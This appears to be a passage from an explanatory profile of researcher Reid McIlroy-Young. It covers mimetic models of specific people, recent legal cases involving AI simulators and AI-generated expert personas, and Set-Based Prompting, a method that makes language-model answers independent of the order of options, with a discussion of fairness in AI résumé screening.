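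Matching moves is also an incomplete test of imitation because the same player may choose differently in similar positions, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues. Suppose a player attacks in 60% of similar positions and defends in the other 40%. A model that always attacks gets the best possible score, 60%, but never defends. Tang and colleagues partly address this by also measuring the probability the model gives to the move played, which improved too.

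### Mimetic models

A model of one player can also serve as a sparring partner for that player's next opponent. McIlroy-Young wrote *Mimetic Models* (2022) with Kleinberg, Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research and Cornell, and other colleagues. *Mimetic Models* defines a mimetic model as one that learns from a specific person's data and simulates what that person would do in new situations. McIlroy-Young and his colleagues consider what happens when people can use such models to rehearse against, replace or multiply someone. Unlike a deepfake video, which usually shows a fixed performance, a mimetic model can respond to what someone does next.

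The paper distinguishes four roles and illustrates them with a job interview. In this version, which adds names and a few details, Dana interviews applicants for an engineering firm, and Omar wants a job there.

| Role | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The person the model simulates | Dana |
| Creator | Whoever builds the model | A software company that uses Dana's public talks and posts |
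| Operator | Whoever uses or runs the model | A careers service that offers practice interviews |
| Interactor | Whoever deals with the model | Omar |

One person can have several roles. If Omar ran the model himself, he would be both operator and interactor.

Omar uses the model as a means when he practises with it 30 times before meeting Dana. He tries being boastful, then modest, and finds out which stories she likes. He may also learn that she owns two dogs and has been through a difficult divorce, and mention both to win her sympathy. Practice could benefit both of them if it helps him explain relevant experience, but it could also help him hide a lack of it.

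When the firm uses the model as an end, it lets the model conduct the interviews and needs Dana less. Automation usually replaces people who do a generic task, but this model is valuable because it copies what is distinctive about her. If it is rude to applicants, they may blame her.

Dana builds a model of herself to answer applicants' emails. She has consented, but Omar may not know whether she or the model wrote to him, and a thank-you note means less if it took no effort. The model could also repeat any prejudice she has with every applicant.

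These problems can arise even when nobody mistakes the model for Dana. Omar knows he is practising with software, but he still has an advantage over applicants who cannot get the model. He has also avoided the risk of revealing something about himself, which people normally take when they sound someone out. Dana's talks were public, but she did not agree to let strangers rehearse ways of influencing her. Omar would keep what he has learned even if she were told about the model.

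McIlroy-Young and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether playing against a model prepares someone better than studying past games. They do not settle what consent or payment a target is owed, or when an operator must disclose the model. They offer no rule for separating acceptable preparation from manipulation, though their examples suggest the rule would differ between a chess match and a first date.

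### Two recent cases

Two cases from 2025 and 2026 resemble the paper's examples. The coverage of them does not quote McIlroy-Young, so the comparison is not his.

The lawyer Neal Katyal argued against President Trump's tariffs at the US Supreme Court in November 2025, and the court ruled them illegal by 6 to 3 in February 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *Neal Katyal draws criticism over TED Talk revealing AI use*, he later said that he had prepared with an AI system trained on 25 years of the justices' questions, and that it predicted some of their questions "almost word for word". Harvey, the company that built the system, describes it as a "sparring partner". This is a model as a means. The justices were the targets, Harvey was the creator, and Katyal was both operator and interactor. It is unclear whether the system fully meets the definition. Greil (2026), a law professor, points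 out that Katyal's talk did not explain how the system used its data or show all of its predictions.

*Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested similar AI simulators by having them predict what a particular justice would say next. Law students and other evaluators found the questions realistic. Most models covered more than 60% of the broad legal issues that the justices raised, but even the best covered at most 41% at a finer level of detail. The simulators almost never posed hypothetical cases, and they objected less than 10% of the time when a lawyer switched to the opponent's side mid-argument. A lawyer who practised only with them could arrive in court overconfident.

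The case also complicates the concern about fairness. Zhang and colleagues note that wealthy firms can already hire former judges for practice hearings. A cheap simulator could therefore narrow the gap between these firms and others, although an exclusive one would widen it.

The second case is a model as an end. In 2025 the writing software Grammarly launched "expert review", which gave paying users AI feedback "inspired" by well-known writers and academics, apparently without asking them. The company withdrew it after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. The journalist Julia Angwin sued its parent company, Superhuman, in March 2026. The complaint alleges that the tool used hundreds of experts' names and public work to produce advice they never gave, according to *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names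 of Journalists, Authors*. Angwin was a target, Superhuman was creator and operator, and the subscribers were interactors. The dispute concerns consent and commercial use, as the framework would predict, but also deception. Ticong (2026), in *Grammarly Sued Over AI Feature That Used Real Experts’ Names Without Consent*, reports that the suit alleges the tool gave the impression of personal reviews by the experts.

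Angwin's objections do not fit one part of the framework. According to the 2022 paper, damage to reputation should matter less when a model is a poor likeness, because people will blame the software for its mistakes. Angwin said the edits under her name "were making the sentences worse", as quoted in Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). But subscribers who do not know how she edits cannot tell that the likeness is poor, so her name can make bad advice seem credible.

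## Harvard, fairness and the order of a language model's input

At Harvard, McIlroy-Young went from studying people's chess moves to studying the choices language models make between options, including job candidates. His undated GitHub profile describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, "working on solving fairness problems with AI". His main paper from this period addresses one such problem, which is that a model may change its answer when the same options appear in a different order.

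On 23 January 2023 he was still a doctoral candidate at Toronto, advised by Anderson, according to the University of Waterloo's notice of his talk there, *Bridging the Gap Between Artificial and Human Intelligence* (2023). By May 2024 he had a Harvard email address, so he probably moved in between. The talk was about chess, but its abstract opens with AI systems that contribute to decisions about people, for example by giving evaluations to a judge.

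At Harvard he worked with Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her research on privacy and fairness. Harvard SEAS's *Cynthia Dwork* lists her as the founder of the Hire Aspirations Institute, which studies fairness in online hiring. In late 2022 her Theory for Society project advertised for postdoctoral fellows. The advertisement, Harvard University's *Postdoctoral Fellowship in Theory for Society*, offered renewable one-year posts on fairness in hiring platforms, with Dwork as mentor. One concern was that members of different groups may describe the same work experience in different words. The timing and subject fit McIlroy-Young's move, but there is no public record that he held one of these fellowships. The evidence that he and Dwork worked together is a joint paper with her as last author. He also continued his chess research, including Maia-2 with Tang and colleagues.

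### Order dependence

A language model processes each token in a text together with its position and the tokens before it. Two prompts that list the same options in different orders are therefore different inputs, even if a person would call them the same question. For example, a model asked which planet is closest to the Sun might pick Mercury from the list "Venus, Mercury, Mars, Earth" and Venus from the same list in reverse.

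In a real example from *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama 2 model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. It got the same question wrong when the four options were in reverse order.

Order can also affect a model's choice when the options are people. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy-Young, 2025) shows Llama 2 picking the best of three résumés in one order and a different one when the order is reversed. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically and the model slightly favours whoever comes first, an applicant named Adams has an advantage over one named Young for every job. Shuffling the list would spread the advantage evenly, but each applicant's result would still depend partly on luck.

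Earlier remedies estimated a model's bias towards certain positions, or towards labels such as A and B, and corrected for it. These methods need a set of comparable cases, and they do not rule out an order effect on any particular question. Another approach is to run the model on every order and combine the answers. This is manageable for four options, which have 24 orders, but not for ten, which have more than 3.6 million.

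### How Set-Based Prompting works

Set-Based Prompting removes the order of chosen pieces of text but keeps the order of the words within each piece. The user marks where each piece begins and ends, and the software removes the marks before the model processes the text. The method does not change the model's weights.

The method changes how the model's attention combines information from different tokens. In simplified form, the result for token i is

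Σⱼ M(i,j) × α(i,j) × W(xⱼ + p(i,j))

where the sum runs over all the tokens j. The list of numbers xⱼ represents token j, and the *positional encoding* p(i,j) adds information about where that token is. The weight α(i,j) sets how much token j counts, and it depends on position as well as content. W is a learned table of numbers. The *attention mask* M(i,j) is 1 if token i can draw on token j and 0 if it cannot.

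A sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. The order of the text can therefore affect the result only through the positions and the mask. Ordinary prompting numbers the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Set-Based Prompting makes two changes:

- *Restarted positions.* Every parallel piece starts from the same position number. The text after the pieces continues from the end of the longest one.
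- *Blocked attention.* A token in one piece can't draw on the other pieces. It can still draw on the text before the pieces and on the earlier part of its own piece. Tokens after the pieces can draw on everything before them.

The paper's example is the phrase "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", in which "aptly quick" and "light reddy brown" are parallel pieces and each word counts as one token.

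| Word | Ordinary position | Ordinarily draws on | New position | Now draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | the | 1 | the |
| aptly | 2 | the, aptly | 2 | the, aptly |
| quick | 3 | the, aptly, quick | 3 | the, aptly, quick |
| light | 4 | the first four words | 2 | the, light |
| reddy | 5 | the first five words | 3 | the, light, reddy |
| brown | 6 | the first six words | 4 | the, light, reddy, brown |
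| fox | 7 | all seven words | 5 | all seven words |

If the two pieces are swapped, the phrase reads "the light reddy brown aptly quick fox". With ordinary prompting, "light" moves from position 4 to position 2 and loses the contributions from "aptly quick", so its result changes. With Set-Based Prompting, "light" stays at position 2 and still receives contributions only from "the" and itself. The other words in the two pieces also keep their positions and contributions. "Fox" stays at position 5, and its result is still the sum of the same seven contributions.

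A language model repeats this calculation in many layers. Because the first layer gives every word the same result in both orders, the second layer starts from the same values, and so on up to the last layer, which produces the same probabilities for the next token. This holds for any number of pieces and any text, so the guarantee does not depend on a sample of test questions. It assumes that no other part of the model uses position, which was true of all the models in the paper. The guarantee fails if the user numbers the options, because the numbers put an order back into the text.

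Restarted positions could give the same guarantee without the blocking, if the mask also followed the new numbers. But "aptly" would then draw on "light", which has the same position number. Training included no such case, so the model's answers would probably get worse. Blocking prevents this for words inside the pieces, but "fox" still draws on two words at position 2 and two at position 3, so the input remains somewhat unlike the training data.

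### What happened to accuracy

McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. They tested eight models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, the largest with 13 billion parameters, or learned numbers. The two main tests were MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of 9,741 questions about everyday knowledge. They put the answer options in quotation marks instead of labelling them. This slightly lowered accuracy, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores.

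They asked the unmodified models each question twice, once with the options in the normal order and once in reverse. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right both times, 10 more only in the normal order and 8 more only in reverse. It scores 55% in one order and 53% in the other, but the paper's range for it would be 45% (right both times) to 63% (right at least once). On CommonsenseQA, Set-Based Prompting scored within this range for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. This standard is lenient, since a score of 46% would pass in the hypothetical example.

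A stricter test ran some of the models on MMLU with the answer options in all 24 orders. For the Llama 2 models, Set-Based Prompting scored within or above the middle half of the 24 results. For Llama 3, it did only as well as the worst order. According to the abstract, the effect on average accuracy is small, which is truer of Llama 2 than of Llama 3.

The paper also concludes from the gap between the two orders that these models are "fundamentally incapable of solving multiple choice questions". This goes too far, because a model may answer some questions reliably and others at random, in which case reordering would mostly change the random answers.

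McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used the first 20 subjects in MMLU to test whether both changes were necessary. Changing only the mask reduced the variation between orders much more than changing only the positions, although the size of the effect differed between models. Both changes were needed to remove the variation completely.

Other tests suggest where the method is most useful. In one, a model received four labelled statements about finance and classified a fifth as positive or negative. It was often more accurate with the four examples as a set than in sequence, even when the sequential version counted as correct if it succeeded in either of two orders. In another, a model answered a question using ten documents, one of which contained the answer. Splitting the documents into a few parallel groups seemed to work better than processing all ten in parallel, although the model still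 reads the documents within each group in order.

Restarting the position numbers also lets a model accept longer texts, because the numbers don't rise as high. Llama 2 produced garbled text from a 6,018-token article about a bridge collapse in Baltimore, but wrote a coherent summary when the researchers made the article's sections parallel. This was a single example, and the researchers left open whether the longer input reduces quality.

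### Three explanations and a follow-up

The paper offers three hypotheses for the loss of accuracy:

1. The model does less computation, because it skips the links between pieces.
2. It has less information when it processes each piece. Normally, it can represent the second option in light of the first.
3. The input is unlike anything in its training.

Results from Llama 3 provide some evidence for the third explanation. The instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests, did much better than the base version when each was credited with the better result from two input orders. With Set-Based Prompting, the two versions did almost equally well, as if the extra training no longer had an effect. If unfamiliar input is the main problem, training on such input should help. Training can't restore the blocked links, but a model might learn to work without them.

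Brown and McIlroy-Young tested this in the follow-up, which they presented at a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. The paper gives his name as Reid McIlroy. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 12,147 MMLU questions, training some models with Set-Based Prompting and others with ordinary prompts.

They also compared two ways of scoring answers during training. The standard method rewards a high probability for the correct answer, even if a wrong answer is almost as probable. The alternative uses the penalty

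L = max(0, m − (p − n))

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, n is that of the most probable wrong answer, and m is the required margin, which they set at 1. If p is −1.2 and n is −1.5, the gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches 1, at which point each token of the correct answer is on average about 2.7 times as probable.

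With Set-Based Prompting, training with the standard penalty lowered accuracy, while training with the margin penalty raised it, especially when the training questions were also in the set format. Both models then scored higher on CommonsenseQA than they had before fine-tuning, even though the earlier scores used the better of two orders. Results were similar on MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. CommonsenseQA and ARC are the better evidence, because the models had trained on the MMLU questions.

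These gains support the third hypothesis, but they do not show that order can be removed without hurting performance. In the main comparison for the base model, Brown and McIlroy-Young tested all the fine-tuned models with Set-Based Prompting and used ordinary prompts only for the original model. A model trained and tested on ordinary questions might have done just as well on average.

To see whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' general ability, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

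| Model | Before | After training with Set-Based Prompting | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.66 | 12.76 | 12.81 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 17.04 | 15.36 | 15.85 |

The base model hardly changed, but the chat model got better at predicting ordinary text, which may mean it lost some of its chat training.

Set-based prompting clearly failed at summarization. The researchers took 20-sentence excerpts from company reports, split each into four parallel groups, and asked the chat model for a summary. The results were much worse than with ordinary prompts, and fine-tuning did not help. For an aviation company, the ordinary summary covered sales growth and the effects of the pandemic, while the set-based one mentioned only the cutbacks, then asked and answered a question about itself. Brown and McIlroy-Young blame the training objective, which rewarded correct answers to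 multiple-choice questions. The task may also be part of the problem, because sentences in a report refer back to earlier ones, so their order carries meaning, unlike the order of answer options.

The newest model in either paper is Llama 3, from 2024, so the results don't show how often models from 2025 and 2026 change their answers when the options are reordered. Better training may make such changes rarer, but it can't rule them out in a model that still uses standard positional encoding and a standard attention mask.

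### Why a consistent choice can still be unfair

Set-Based Prompting guarantees that a model will rank two résumés in the same order whichever it is given first. If the résumés differ only in the name and the model ranks one name higher, that person will come out ahead every time. A model that always picked the first résumé would treat the two names more equally, provided someone shuffled the list.

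Experiments have found preferences of this kind. In a simulated hiring study, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found significant racial and gender discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they added 80 names that signalled Black or white men or women to anonymous résumés, so that equally qualified candidates differed only in apparent race and gender, and had language models rank the résumés for real job descriptions.

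Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found moderate disparities in the other direction, slightly favouring women and non-white candidates. They suspect that later training meant to correct bias caused this. The direction seems to depend on the model and the test, but removing the order of the input would not correct either result.

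Order dependence and discrimination may have a common source. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models used to retrieve résumés could react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones. They suggest that some unfairness comes from a general oversensitivity to small changes. Set-Based Prompting removes sensitivity to order, but it does not address the concern in Dwork's fellowship advertisement, because two applicants may still describe the same job differently, one writing "led a team" and the other "helped a team".

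This matters because employers already use algorithms to screen applicants on a large scale. Researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities studied more than 4 million applications and found that more than a quarter of those from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination (Fortune, 2026). Such a result is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. Detecting such a disparity requires comparing outcomes between groups, which a test of order dependence does not do.

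### The last documented post

McIlroy-Young's last documented position is the Harvard postdoc. The latest dated evidence is the July 2025 preprint of "Learning to Imitate with Less" by Tang and colleagues, which lists him at Harvard. ML Anthology's entry for the 2026 journal version gives no affiliations.
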